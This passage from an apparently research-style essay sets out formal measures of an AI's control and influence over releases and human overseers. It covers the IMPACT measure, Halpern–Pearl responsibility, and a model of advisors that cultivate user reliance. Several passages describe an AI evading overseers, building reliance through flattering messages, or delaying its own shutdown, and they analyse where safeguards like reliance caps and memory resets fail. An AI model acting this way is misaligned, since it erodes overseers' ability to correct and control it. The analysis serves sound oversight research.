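- An AI that sees the switch is always right. It leaves only the 1 bit for the switch and removes 10.

Seeing one bit added 5 bits to the reduction, and it would add more in a longer box. The theorem still holds because Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* defines $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ as the most a blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution, not what it achieves here. If the switch were certain to be in position 0, a blind controller could remove all 10 bits, so the bound for this box is 11 bits. An overseer should therefore not assume that leaking one bit to an AI gives it only a little extra control.

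Later work has widened the result. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions similar limits for controllers that act repeatedly. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to general convex cost functions. This matters because low entropy doesn't show whether the result is the one anybody wanted. Touchette and Lloyd accept that control takes more than limiting entropy. An agent can also have a large effect by making the outcome less certain. If an AI turns a guaranteed release into a coin toss, the total variation distance is 1/2 and the entropy rises by one bit.

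### Effects on other agents

An outcome may matter mainly for what it does to someone else. *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, an unreviewed post by a researcher who writes as midco, proposes a measure of how much each player's choice shifts the expected value of any numerical outcome. The post introduces it with three coin games:

- **Counting heads:** every player flips a coin, and the reward is the number of heads. Heads is worth 1 more than tails.
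- **Odd heads:** the players win if the number of heads is odd. If everyone flips blindly, neither side of any one coin improves the chance of winning.
- **Shouting:** a referee flips a coin, every player shouts the result, and everyone wins if it is heads. The players always win when a given player shouts "heads", but the shouting does nothing.

In the last game, as with the matching voters, a player's action predicts the result without causing it. IMPACT deals with this by drawing the variables as a network with arrows from causes to effects. A choice's IMPACT is how far the expected outcome moves when we learn that choice, compared with knowing only its direct causes. Once we know how the referee's coin landed, learning the shouts doesn't change the expected outcome, so they have an IMPACT of zero and all the IMPACT belongs to the coin.

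Under the majority rule with three fair coins, the expected release rate is 1/2. Learning that the AI voted yes raises it to 3/4, and learning that it voted no lowers it to 1/4, so the AI's IMPACT is plus or minus 1/4. This matches the coin row in the earlier table because IMPACT uses the agent's usual behavior as the baseline. If the AI votes yes 99% of the time, a yes vote raises the expected release rate by only 0.005. An AI that always votes yes has no IMPACT, even if its vote decides half of all releases.

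The post also proves that IMPACT is scarce, in that the variances of each variable's IMPACT can't add up to more than the variance of the outcome. With three coin-tossing voters, each contributes 1/16, for a total of 3/16, while the variance of the release is 1/4. The remaining 1/16 comes from how the votes combine. In the odd-heads game, the total is zero because all of the variance comes from how the coins combine.

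A player who makes mistakes can have more IMPACT on their own success than one who plays well. In a Nash equilibrium, every action that a player sometimes takes gives that player the same expected reward. Learning which action the player took therefore doesn't change the reward we expect for them, so their choices have no IMPACT on their own success.

Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure influence by the difference between the best and the worst that one agent could do to another. Let $Q_j$ be agent $j$'s expected long-run reward, relative to its usual average, after the agents take a particular set of actions in state $s$. Agent $i$'s impact on $j$ at that moment is

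$$U^{i \to j}(s,a) = \max_{a_i} Q_j(s, a_{-i}, a_i) - \min_{a_i} Q_j(s, a_{-i}, a_i) ,$$

where $a_{-i}$ denotes the other agents' actions. The total impact measurement averages this over all the states and actions that come up in practice. The state impact measurement averages it within one state, which can reveal an agent that rarely matters but matters a lot in one situation.

Suppose a reviewer gets a reward of 1 whenever a change goes out. Under the majority rule with fair coins, the AI's total impact on that reviewer is 1/2, the probability that its vote is pivotal. This holds even if the AI votes yes 99% of the time. The measure therefore mixes potential and exercised control, because it includes actions the agent may rarely take but weights each situation by how often the agents' actual behaviour leads to it.

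To test whether agents could learn these values from experience, Pieroth and colleagues built random environments with five agents, five states and two actions per agent. They calculated the true values exactly and compared them with the estimates. Over 50 runs, the errors shrank as the agents gathered experience, though more slowly while the agents were still changing their policies. Surprisingly, the final errors were larger when fewer agents depended on one another. The method recognises that one agent has no effect on another only if it finds no difference between the best and worst actions. Any error in the estimate of $Q_j$ creates an apparent difference, so the method tends to report influence where there is none.

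Their other experiment was a game in which three agents collect coins on a 10 × 10 grid. An agent gains 1 for picking up any coin, but in some thefts the coin's owner also loses 2.

| Thief | Owners who lose 2 | Estimated impact over 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | Agents 2 and 3 | High on all three agents |
| **Agent 2** | Agent 3 | High on itself and agent 3, low on agent 1 |
| **Agent 3** | None | High mainly on itself |

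The estimates matched the penalties, although the penalties weren't an input to the method. This supports using the method to find out which agents can harm which others in a system that nobody fully understands. However, the proof that the estimates converge may not cover this game, because the agents used neural networks to approximate the rewards. The method also measures only effects on agents' rewards, so it counts an AI as having no impact if it changes only things that no agent is rewarded for.

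A single number may also give the affected agent too little information. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) describes influence by everything one agent needs to know about the others to choose its best response. For example, a waiter needs to know how long the cook will take to prepare a dish, but not how the cook prepares it. This description is more useful to the waiter than a score, but it doesn't let us say which of two cooks has more influence.

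### Does it help to know that the AI exists?

One idea for keeping an AI's influence low is to ask whether someone predicting the future would care if the AI had been switched on. Let $X$ be the event that it was, and let $v$ be some quantity that depends on how the future goes. The AI's importance for $v$ is

$$\big| \mathbb{E}[v \mid X] - \mathbb{E}[v \mid \neg X] \big| ,$$

and its overall importance is the largest value over a wide class of such quantities. The class has to leave out any $v$ that refers to the AI itself, because "1 if the AI is on, 0 if it is off" would make every AI important.

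If $v$ could be any function of the outcome with values between 0 and 1, the largest difference in this test would be the total variation distance between the outcome distributions with and without the AI. Restricting $v$ to a smaller class of functions lets us choose which differences count.

The result still needs a scale, which the proposal sets by comparison with other agents. An agent's influence is hard to define in general, but we can describe agents that would clearly have a lot of it, such as an AI that expands without limit to maximise some quantity. We can then require the AI in question to have far less influence than such a maximiser. A much stricter standard would be that the AI's existence matters no more than whether a single person lives or dies. The maximiser can be hypothetical, since the test only needs predictions about what would happen if it existed.

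The release example shows two weaknesses in the test. Under the veto rule, a change can't go out without the AI's approval, so an AI that blocks everything has the same effect as one that is switched off. The test scores its influence as zero, even if the company would otherwise have given the job to a person who approved most changes. The test can also show influence that isn't there. If the company switches the AI on only in busy weeks, its being on predicts more releases even if it has no effect on them. Switching it on at random would fix the second problem but not the first, which comes from using the switched-off AI as the baseline.

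### Was the agent a cause?

Investigators often ask whether an agent caused a particular past event. They can check whether the event would still have happened if the agent had acted differently, but this test fails when other agents' actions were enough to produce the event. If eleven people vote unanimously for a proposal that needs a majority, no single vote changed the result, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody caused the proposal to pass.

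Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause handles such cases by allowing other circumstances to vary. Roughly, an action caused an event if both occurred and the event would have depended on the action under some permitted change to those circumstances. The definition restricts which changes are permitted, because otherwise an investigator could make anything a cause of anything by changing enough circumstances.

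Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this into a degree of responsibility. If $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the event depends on the agent's action, the agent's responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1} ,$$

and it is 0 if the action was not a cause at all. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides to make it 6–5, at which point one more switch would reverse the result. Each voter's responsibility is therefore 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, the result already depends on every winning vote, so each of the six winners has a responsibility of 1 and each of the losers has 0.

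These values add up to 11/6 in the unanimous vote and to 6 in the close one, so they aren't shares, unlike the Shapley values we used to divide responsibility for a release. Under the majority rule, each voter has a value of 1/2 if the vote to release is unanimous, and each of the two voters in the majority has a value of 1 if it is 2–1.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the responsibility an agent should expect given what it knew when it acted. Suppose the AI votes for a change without knowing how the reviewers' coins landed. Its responsibility for a release is 1/2 if both vote yes (probability 1/4), 1 if they split (probability 1/2), and 0 if both vote no, since the change isn't released. Its blame is $\frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{8}$. This is more than the 1/2 we get from comparing its yes vote with a no vote, because the AI also gets some responsibility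 for releases that would have happened without its yes vote.

Whether something counts as a cause depends on what the causal model allows to vary. Suppose the AI passes a change on day 3 under the delay rule. If the deadline is a fixed part of the model, the AI didn't cause the release. If the model includes a timer that could have failed, the release would have depended on the AI had the timer broken. Since only that one thing had to be different, the AI has a responsibility of 1/2, even though it behaves the same way in both models.

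Causal models can also represent an agent's incentives. Carey says that an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is part of how every optimal policy earns its reward. A recommender rewarded for clicks may have such an incentive over its users' opinions, because changing opinions can change what people click on. We can rule out the incentive if the causal diagram has no path from the agent's decision through the variable to its reward. But we can't infer from a path how strong the incentive is or how much influence the agent has. A recommender may have the incentive but barely be able to shift anyone's opinions, or it may transform them as a side effect without having the incentive.

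### When somebody pushes back

All of these comparisons can miss an agent when something else counteracts it. Suppose a thermostat set to 90°F controls a furnace, and someone turns on an air conditioner in the same room. If the furnace is powerful enough, the room stays at almost exactly 90°F. The total variation distance between the temperature distributions with and without the air conditioner is close to zero if we round to the nearest degree, and the air conditioner has almost no optimization power over the temperature. But the furnace has to work noticeably harder, supplying 3 more kilowatts of heat if the air conditioner removes 3 kilowatts.

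An AI that keeps trying to get around its overseers, and fails every time because they work nights to stop it, would look harmless in a record of outcomes. We can detect it by counting the overseers' effort as an outcome, just as we could read the furnace's fuel meter. We can also ask what the AI would have achieved if the overseers had not responded, just as the air conditioner would cool the room if the furnace were locked at its earlier output. The AI appears harmless if the baseline lets the overseers respond, but not if it holds their response fixed. The second baseline is the one that matters if the overseers might not always keep up their effort.

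## How can an agent control outcomes through people who are free to refuse?

Overseers who could reject an AI's advice often follow it. When they do, the AI can decide outcomes it has no formal power to force. Its control therefore depends on how often people refuse as well as on whether the rules let them.

### Copying the AI's vote

Suppose that under the majority rule each reviewer independently copies the AI's vote with probability $e$ and otherwise tosses a fair coin. A reviewer votes against the AI only if they toss the coin and it lands on the other side, which has probability $(1-e)/2$. The AI loses only if both reviewers vote against it, so it loses with probability $(1-e)^2/4$. The change therefore goes out with probability $1-(1-e)^2/4$ if the AI votes for it and $(1-e)^2/4$ if the AI votes against it. The difference is the AI's effect on the release probability:

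$$1 - \frac{(1-e)^2}{2} .$$

This effect has two parts. If we switch the AI's vote but hold the reviewers' votes fixed, the result changes only when the reviewers split, which happens with probability $(1-e^2)/2$. Letting the reviewers respond to the switch adds $e$ to the effect.

| Chance that a reviewer copies the AI | Effect of the AI's own vote | Effect through the reviewers | Total effect | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
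|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| **0.5** | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The two indices stay the same because they depend only on the voting rule. The AI would still have influence without a vote. If a third human replaces the AI on the panel and all three humans copy its advice half the time, the advice still changes the release probability by 0.69.

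Voting theorists have a framework for this. Grabisch and Rusinowska (2010), in *A model of influence in a social network*, separate each voter's inclination from the vote that the voter casts after hearing from others. They start from an index that Hoede and Bakker introduced in 1982 and that later work generalised. For voter $k$ among $n$ voters, the generalised index is

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\Big( \sum_{i:\, i_k = +1} g(Bi) \;-\; \sum_{i:\, i_k = -1} g(Bi) \Big) ,$$

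where $i$ lists everyone's inclinations as $+1$ for yes or $-1$ for no, $B$ turns inclinations into votes, and $g$ is the group's decision, also $+1$ or $-1$. This equals the probability of a yes when $k$ is inclined to yes, minus the probability of a yes when $k$ is inclined to no. It is the same difference that we calculated for the AI, except that $B$ contains no coin tosses.

The index can't show who influences whom. In the paper's main example, two parents and their child vote by majority on whether to go on a bicycle trip. The child follows the parents if they agree and otherwise votes by preference. All three score 1/2, although the child influences nobody. The parents' influence over the child never changes the result, because two parents who agree already have a majority.

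Grabisch and Rusinowska therefore add indices for influence itself. One covers the cases where a group agrees and another person leans the opposite way, and it is the share of those cases in which that person ends up voting with the group. By this measure, the parents together have an influence of 1 over the child, either parent alone has 1/2, and the child has 0 over each parent. A stricter version counts only the cases where everyone outside the group leans the other way, so that nobody else could be responsible for the switch. Each parent alone has an influence of 0 over the child on this version.

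In the release example, the AI's influence over each reviewer on the first of these measures is $e$. A company could estimate $e$ by asking reviewers to record a vote before they see the AI's, then counting how often those who disagree with the AI switch. But recording a vote may make people less willing to change it, so the estimate could be too low for reviewers who normally see the AI's vote before recording their own.

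### Influence over people who choose freely

An AI can also steer people who follow their own preferences every time. Lorini and Sartor (2014), in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, define this kind of influence using STIT, the logic of what an agent's present choice guarantees. Agent $i$ influences agent $j$ to do something if $i$'s choice guarantees that every rational choice $j$ could then make leads $j$ to do it. "Rational" here means only that the choice fits $j$'s own preferences. *A Computationally Grounded Logic of 'Seeing-to-it-that'* restates the definition in a form that software can check:

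$$[i \text{ infl } j]\,\varphi \;=\; [i \text{ cstit}]\, X\big( \text{Rat}_j \to [j \text{ dstit}]\,\varphi \big) .$$

Here "cstit" is the Chellas version of "seeing to it that" and "dstit" is the deliberative version. The formula means that $i$ sees to it that, in the next state, if $j$ is rational then $j$ deliberately sees to it that $\varphi$.

In Lorini and Sartor's example, there is an apple, a banana and a pear on a table. One person eats a fruit, and then a second person eats one of the two that are left. The second person likes apples best and pears least.

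| The first person eats | Left on the table | The second person eats |
|---|---|---|
| **Apple** | Banana and pear | Banana |
| **Banana** | Apple and pear | Apple |
| **Pear** | Apple and banana | Apple |

The first person eats the apple and so influences the second to eat the banana. Under ordinary STIT, the first person does not see to it that the banana is eaten, because the second person could take the pear. Influence also requires that possibility, because if only the banana were left, the second person would have no choice to influence.

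Lorini and Sartor take their view of freedom from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that people act freely if they would have acted otherwise had they chosen to. On this view, one person can determine another's choice without making it less free, by adding or removing options or by changing what each option is worth to the other person. An AI with selection power removes options, because it decides which ones reach the people who vote. An AI can also make approving a change worth more to a reviewer by offering to do all the follow-up work if the reviewer approves it.

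An agent can influence another without giving an order. In the second version of the heating example in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of 'Seeing-to-it-that'*, agent 2 wants to save energy and prefers the window closed whenever the heating is on. Agent 1 can get agent 2 to close the window just by switching on the heating.

Influence becomes something like control when an agent can choose whether to exert it. In later work from 2021, Lorini and Sartor treat controllability as an agent's capacity to influence another to perform an action. The first person at the table can influence the second to eat the apple or to eat the banana. If the second person sticks to the stated preferences, the first can either ensure that the banana is eaten or prevent it, as Garrabrant's definition of control requires. But an agent that controls people only through their preferences is limited by those preferences.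 The first person can't get the second to eat the pear, because there is always something the second likes better left on the table.

This definition gives only a yes-or-no answer, and it requires knowing those preferences. If a reviewer is indifferent between approving and refusing, both choices are rational, so the AI has not influenced the reviewer to approve. A reviewer who follows the AI 99% of the time counts as influenced only if refusing would have been irrational in the remaining 1% of cases. The copying model does measure how often people follow the AI, but it doesn't explain why they do.

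*Influence and Responsibility* (Lorini and Sartor, 2015) uses the same logic to define influence-based responsibility, which an agent has when it causes another agent to commit a violation. The paper compares this to an accomplice's legal responsibility. Suppose company policy forbids a certain change, and a reviewer approves it only because the AI has offered to do the follow-up work. The reviewer could have refused and commits the primary violation. The AI has influence-based responsibility for that violation, even if the AI had no vote.

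Their account of influence includes people who unintentionally make an action easier or harder for someone else, for example by using up a resource. The first person at the table may have wanted an apple without meaning to affect anyone else's choice. The definition is therefore useful for tracing how an AI contributed to a decision, but deciding whether anyone deserves blame takes more information.

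### An advisor that changes how much people rely on it

The copying model treats $e$ as fixed. In August 2026, Oberman published a model in which the advisor's messages change $e$. The model tests "boxing", an old idea in AI safety that an AI is safe if it can only answer questions, since people can always ignore the answers. Oberman's example is someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The assistant is usually right, so the person stops checking. A year later, they follow its directions turn by turn and couldn't find the route alone.

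Let $x_t$ be the state of the world in round $t$, $m_t$ the advisor's message and $\varepsilon_t$ the person's reliance, which is the probability that they do what the message says. The probability that the next state is $x'$ combines two cases, following the advice and ignoring it:

$$\Pr(x_{t+1} = x') = \varepsilon_t\, D(x' \mid x_t, m_t) + (1-\varepsilon_t)\, T_0(x' \mid x_t) .$$

$T_0$ gives the probabilities of the next state if the person does what they would have done anyway, and $D$ gives them if the person follows the message. Reliance itself changes according to

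$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t) .$$

The number $\eta(m_t)$ measures how strongly a message builds reliance, and it is high for flattering or engaging messages. The factor $1-\varepsilon_t$ makes reliance grow more slowly as it approaches 1, and $\delta$ is the rate at which reliance fades. If $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, reliance rises from 0 to 0.10 after one message and 0.19 after two. If $\delta = 0.05$ instead, reliance settles at $\eta/(\eta+\delta) = 2/3$.

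Oberman measures the person's power and the advisor's power differently. The person's power is what they can guarantee whatever the advisor says:

$$W_u(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma} V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon) .$$

$u$ is a utility function, $V_u$ is the total discounted utility, $\pi$ is the person's own policy and $\sigma$ is the advisor's policy for sending messages. The person picks the best policy against the most harmful possible advisor. The calculation holds reliance at its current level, and $\pi$ can't depend on the messages. The worst-case assumption is deliberate. Oberman links it to the republican idea in political philosophy that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does.

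The advisor's power is the furthest it could move events from the person's default course:

$$\text{Dev}(x,\varepsilon) = \sup_{\sigma} \text{TV}\big( f_x^{\sigma,\varepsilon},\, f_x^{T_0} \big) .$$

Each $f$ is a discounted record of states and actions, as in Oberman's comparison of futures, and TV is the total variation distance. This measure counts the ability to ruin things as power, which is reasonable for assessing a threat but would be a strange way to measure what a person can do for themselves.

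In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Without an advisor, they always choose the hard task. When an advisor always recommends the easy task, they choose it a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. The person can therefore guarantee only $1-\varepsilon$ per round, and the advisor's power is $\varepsilon$.

More generally, Oberman proves that raising $\varepsilon$ never increases $W_u$, for any utility function, under an "Echo" assumption. The assumption is that for every action the person could take, the advisor has a message, or a random mix of messages, that recommends the action and has the same effects. An advisor that people rely on more can then imitate one they rely on less by using the extra reliance to tell people to do what they already intended, so it loses no options and may gain some. Oberman considers the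 assumption realistic for language models because they can write almost anything.

The Echo assumption matters because, if an advisor could only give good advice, relying on it more could increase what a person can guarantee. Suppose a navigation tool can show only the fastest route, which the driver would never find alone. Relying on it more makes a quick journey more certain. The tool violates Echo because it can't recommend the driver's usual slower route.

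Oberman also bounds how much a given level of reliance can lower the guaranteed total utility. If utility lies between 0 and 1 each round and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the total is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and reliance of $\varepsilon$ can lower the guaranteed total by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the bound for 1% reliance is a fifth of the maximum total. For 5% reliance, the bound equals the maximum total, so it is uninformative.

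### When building reliance pays

An advisor can build reliance without wanting power. Oberman considers an advisor that earns approval from the user each round. The approval is $q(m) + \alpha\varepsilon$, where $q(m)$ depends on the message and $\alpha\varepsilon$ is a bonus the advisor gets because people who already defer to it question it less. The advisor can send either the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful message that builds reliance, which earns $c$ less approval that round.

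If reliance starts at zero and doesn't fade, one such message raises it by $\eta$. The advisor then gains $\alpha\eta$ in every later round, which is worth $\alpha\eta\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ today. This exceeds the cost $c$ when

$$\gamma > \gamma^* = \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c} .$$

Below this patience threshold, the advisor's best policy is to answer every time. Above it, the best policy is to build reliance until it reaches $1 - c(1-\gamma)/(\alpha\eta\gamma)$ and then stop. This stopping point approaches 1 as the advisor becomes more patient. If reliance fades, the threshold rises to $c/(\alpha\eta + c(1-\delta))$, and Oberman has no exact formula for when the advisor should stop.

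A longer relationship can have the same effect as greater patience. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, $c = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, and the operator resets reliance to zero after each session by wiping the advisor's memory. A message that builds reliance in the first round lowers the payoff by 0.1 in that round and raises it by 0.01 in each remaining round, before discounting.

| Rounds in a session | Cost | Discounted gain | Does building reliance pay? |
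|---|---|---|---|
| **15** | 0.1 | 0.0973 | No |
| **16** | 0.1 | 0.1020 | Yes |

The best advisor therefore builds no reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds. In sessions of sixteen, it sends only one message to build reliance, which rises to 1%. Without resets, the same advisor would build reliance for 64 rounds, until reliance reached about 47%. If both reviewers in the copying model relied on the AI this much, the AI's effect on the release probability would be 0.86 instead of 0.5.

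Oberman chose the parameters for illustration, so the number sixteen has no special meaning for real products. Halving the cost $c$ would lower it to seven. But in real products too, the same advisor, trained on the same reward, can have different incentives in two deployments if one has a longer memory. A safety test that uses only short conversations could miss this difference.

### Which safeguards limit the loss

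Oberman splits the person's loss by round $t$ into three terms:

$$\text{Dis}_t = L_{\text{disp}}(t) + L_{\text{chan}}(t) - \mathbb{E}[\text{Ben}_t] .$$

The displacement term $L_{\text{disp}}$ is how much worse the person's situation has become, judged by what they could now achieve alone. The channel term $L_{\text{chan}}$ is how much less they can guarantee, because they rely on the advisor, than they could now achieve alone. The last term is a credit for an advisor that treats them better than the worst possible advisor would.

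This credit can hide a loss of control. Suppose the advisor in the two-task example always recommends the hard task, which the person would have chosen anyway. The person loses nothing and $\text{Dis}_t$ is zero, but if the advisor changes its behaviour, they can guarantee only $1-\varepsilon$ per round. An auditor should therefore report the guaranteed value as well as the total.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves open |
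|---|---|---|
| **Checking reliance once, at launch** | Nothing useful | Later growth in reliance, and all the losses that follow |
| **An outside cap on reliance** | The channel term | The incentive to build reliance below the cap, and displacement |
| **Resetting reliance after short sessions** | The incentive to build reliance | Reliance within a session, and displacement |

The launch check in Oberman's model certifies the person's starting level of reliance and requires that no message shift their behaviour by more than their current reliance. Every message passes, because a person who follows advice 10% of the time can't be moved by more than 10%. A stricter limit on each message wouldn't stop reliance from growing, since a flattering message can build it while recommending exactly what the person had planned. For any starting level below 1, a patient enough advisor can eventually take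 away almost everything the person could guarantee.

A cap works better because the conversation can't change it. If reliance never exceeds $\bar{\varepsilon}$, the channel term never exceeds $\bar{\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)^2$. But even a small chance of being followed each round can add up when the effects are permanent. Suppose the world starts in a good state worth 1 per round, and following a harmful message moves it permanently to a bad state worth 0. With reliance capped at 1%, an advisor that sends this message every round has a 63% chance of causing this move within 100 rounds, and over 99% within 500.

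With $\gamma = 0.95$, the person loses only 16% of the total value to this advisor when the loss is measured from launch, because discounting gives later losses little weight. The loss is nearly total when measured from a much later date. Both figures are correct, so anyone who claims that a cap limits the damage has to say which date they are measuring from.

Resets remove the incentive to build reliance, provided that sessions are short enough, that reliance doesn't fade within a session, and that each reset returns it to zero. But they don't limit what happens within a session if the user starts out trusting or the advisor builds rapport quickly. They also remove memory that people find useful, just as a cap limits good advice along with bad. No safeguard in the paper limits displacement, which Oberman lists as an open problem.

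### Changing wants, fading skills and second thoughts

The model holds a person's utility function fixed, so it leaves out influence from an advisor that gradually changes what the person wants. Such an advisor would not need the person to act against their wishes. Oberman connects this to the political theorist Steven Lukes, who described shaping people's wants as a form of power whose subjects report no grievance. Lorini and Sartor's definition has a similar gap, since it takes the influenced person's preferences as given.

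The model also leaves out fading skills. It always compares the person with what they could do alone at launch, but a driver who never navigates gets worse at it. This can happen even if the advisor has no incentive to cause it, and a reset would restore the person's independence but not their ability.

The third omission makes the model underestimate what some people can guarantee. In the model, a person either obeys a message or ignores it, but a real driver who is told to turn might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that someone who can use advice this way can guarantee at least as much as someone who can't. The two guarantees are equal at zero reliance and at full reliance, but nobody has proved that the guarantee of the person who can use advice this way falls steadily in between.

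The model also simplifies by assuming that reliance depends only on how strongly messages cultivate it, not on whether the advice was good. In the two-task example, the person keeps trusting an advisor that only ever steers them towards the worthless task, though many people would notice that the advice was bad. Oberman defends this as a worst-case assumption, which is appropriate for the proofs about what a person can guarantee. It is less convincing as a prediction of how quickly reliance would grow, because an advisor that had to give good advice to keep its users would face a constraint that the model doesn't include.

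## Can an agent control when something happens without controlling whether it happens?

An agent that can't prevent an event may still be able to postpone it. Under the delay rule, the AI can hold a change back until day 3, when it goes out regardless, while the veto rule lets it hold the change back forever. Empowerment and POWER both score the veto rule higher, but each combines control over when the change happens and control over whether it happens in a single number, so an auditor has to separate them. The difference can matter a lot for shutdown, since an AI that can put off its own shutdown by an hour poses a different problem from one that can refuse to shut down.

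### Control over timing alone

Planning researchers study problems in which only the timing of events can be controlled. *Uncertainty in Soft Temporal Constraint Problems* (2011) describes one type, the Simple Temporal Problem with Uncertainty, which goes back to work by Vidal and Fargier in 1999. Every activity in such a problem ends. The agent chooses when each activity starts and when some of them end, but "nature" decides when the others end. The agent knows only that each of those endings will fall within a given interval, and it observes the ending when it happens.

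Suppose a change goes out when a test finishes, and an AI must start the test on day 1, 2 or 3. If the test takes one or two days, the AI controls whether the change is out by day 3, because starting on day 1 guarantees it and starting on day 3 prevents it. But if the test can take up to three days, the AI doesn't control whether the change is out by any particular date, because tests started on day 1 and day 3 could both finish on day 4. To control whether the change is out by some date, the AI needs the gap between its earliest and latest start dates to be larger than the gap between the shortest and longest possible test lengths.

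### Formulas with deadlines

We can state the difference between the delay rule and the veto rule exactly in time-bounded versions of ATL, the logic of what agents can guarantee. $G_{\le k}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ stays true through day $k$, and $F_{\le k}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ becomes true by the end of day $k$. The table shows which formulas are true at the start of day 1.

| Claim | Formula | Delay rule | Veto rule |
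|---|---|---|---|
| **The AI can get the change out by day 2** | $\langle\langle \text{AI} \rangle\rangle F_{\le 2}\,\text{released}$ | True | True |
| **The AI can hold it back through day 2** | $\langle\langle \text{AI} \rangle\rangle G_{\le 2}\,\neg\text{released}$ | True | True |
| **The AI can hold it back forever** | $\langle\langle \text{AI} \rangle\rangle G\,\neg\text{released}$ | False | True |
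| **It goes out by day 3 whatever anyone does** | $\langle\langle \emptyset \rangle\rangle F_{\le 3}\,\text{released}$ | True | False |

Only the last two rows, which concern day 3 and beyond, distinguish the rules.

The algorithm that checks whether the AI can hold a change back forever also shows how long the AI can delay one. If a state remains after $k$ rounds of removal, the AI can delay the release for $k$ more days from that state. Under the delay rule, day 1 remains after two rounds, so the AI can guarantee a delay of at most two days.

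### Splitting the bits

Under the delay rule, all of the AI's measured control is over the date. If we ignore the date, its empowerment falls from $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits to 0, and its POWER falls from 3/4 to 1/2, the value for an AI with no control.

The veto rule is harder to split because the AI controls both whether the change goes out and when. Let $A$ be the AI's choice and $O$ the outcome. Let $W$ record whether the change goes out and $T$ the date if it does. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

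$$I(A;O) = I(A;W) + I(A;T \mid W) .$$

The AI reaches its full 2 bits by choosing each of the four outcomes with probability 1/4. It then blocks a quarter of all changes, so $W$ accounts for $H(1/4) \approx 0.81$ bits. Each of the remaining changes goes out on one of three equally likely dates, so $T$ accounts for $\frac{3}{4} \log_2 3 \approx 1.19$ bits.

This split depends on how the AI behaves, as other ways of choosing under the veto rule show.

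| How the AI chooses | Whether | When | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All four outcomes equally likely** | 0.81 | 1.19 | 2 |
| **A coin flip each day** | 0.54 | 1.21 | 1.75 |
| **Blocks half, spreads the rest evenly over the days** | 1 | 0.79 | 1.79 |
| **Never blocks, spreads releases evenly over the days** | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

The AI's capacity is 1 bit for whether the change goes out and 1.58 bits for when. These add up to 2.58 bits, more than its total capacity of 2 bits, because the AI can't reach both maximums at once. It must block half of all changes to get the full bit for whether, but a blocked change has no date, so it must never block anything to get the full 1.58 bits for when.

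An auditor should therefore report the two capacities separately rather than rely on their total. The total becomes more misleading as the number of possible dates grows. Suppose both rules run for 30 days instead of three.

| | Delay rule, 30 days | Veto rule, 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| **Total empowerment** | 4.91 bits | 4.95 bits |
| **POWER, a separate reward for each outcome** | 0.968 | 0.969 |
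| **Empowerment over whether the change goes out** | 0 bits | 1 bit |

By the first two measures, the AIs are almost identical, even though only one of them can cancel a release.

### How discounting blurs the line

Many measures of value and power discount later rewards, which makes a delay look like a partial loss. For example, a release worth 1 on day 1 might be worth $\gamma < 1$ on day 2 and $\gamma^2$ on day 3.

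| $\gamma$ | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| **0.5** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **0.1** | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |

An AI that delays the change until day 3 destroys 19% of the change's value at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 99% at $\gamma = 0.1$. At $\gamma = 0.1$, a measure based on this value therefore barely distinguishes a two-day delay from a permanent block. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, any fixed delay, even one of a hundred years, destroys almost none of the value.

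The effect of a discount factor also depends on the length of a time step. A discount factor of 0.9 per day leaves 81% of the value after two days. If someone rebuilds the model with hourly steps but keeps the factor at 0.9, less than 1% is left after two days. To get the original result, they would have to raise the factor to about 0.996.

Discounting makes sense because people often care about delay, but a discounted score can't show whether an AI delayed an outcome or prevented it. We can tell which happened from the probability of a release and the distribution of its date, both without discounting.

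### Does changing the date cause the event?

After a release, an investigator may ask whether an AI caused it if the AI only affected the date. Philosophers have argued about a similar question since Bennett (1987) described a forest fire in *Event-causation*. Heavy rain fell in April, and electrical storms followed in May and June. Lightning started a fire in June, but without the rain the forest would have caught fire in May. Bennett finds it unacceptable to say that the rain caused the fire.

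This is a problem for the theory that one event causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first. If the date is essential to an event, the June fire would not have occurred without the rain, so the theory counts the rain as a cause. If the date is not essential, the same fire would have happened earlier without the rain. But then we should also say that lightning doesn't cause a fire if the forest would have burned later anyway, and people do call such lightning a cause.

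People usually count whatever hastens an event as a cause of it, but not whatever delays it. Bennett calls this the "asymmetry fact". To show how strong it is, he imagines that someone's movement affected when a stone fell from a wall. From this alone, we can't guess whether observers would say that the movement caused the fall. It would help to know whether the stone would otherwise have fallen later or earlier. On Bennett's account, to cause a fire is to make something burn at a certain time "rather than later or never".

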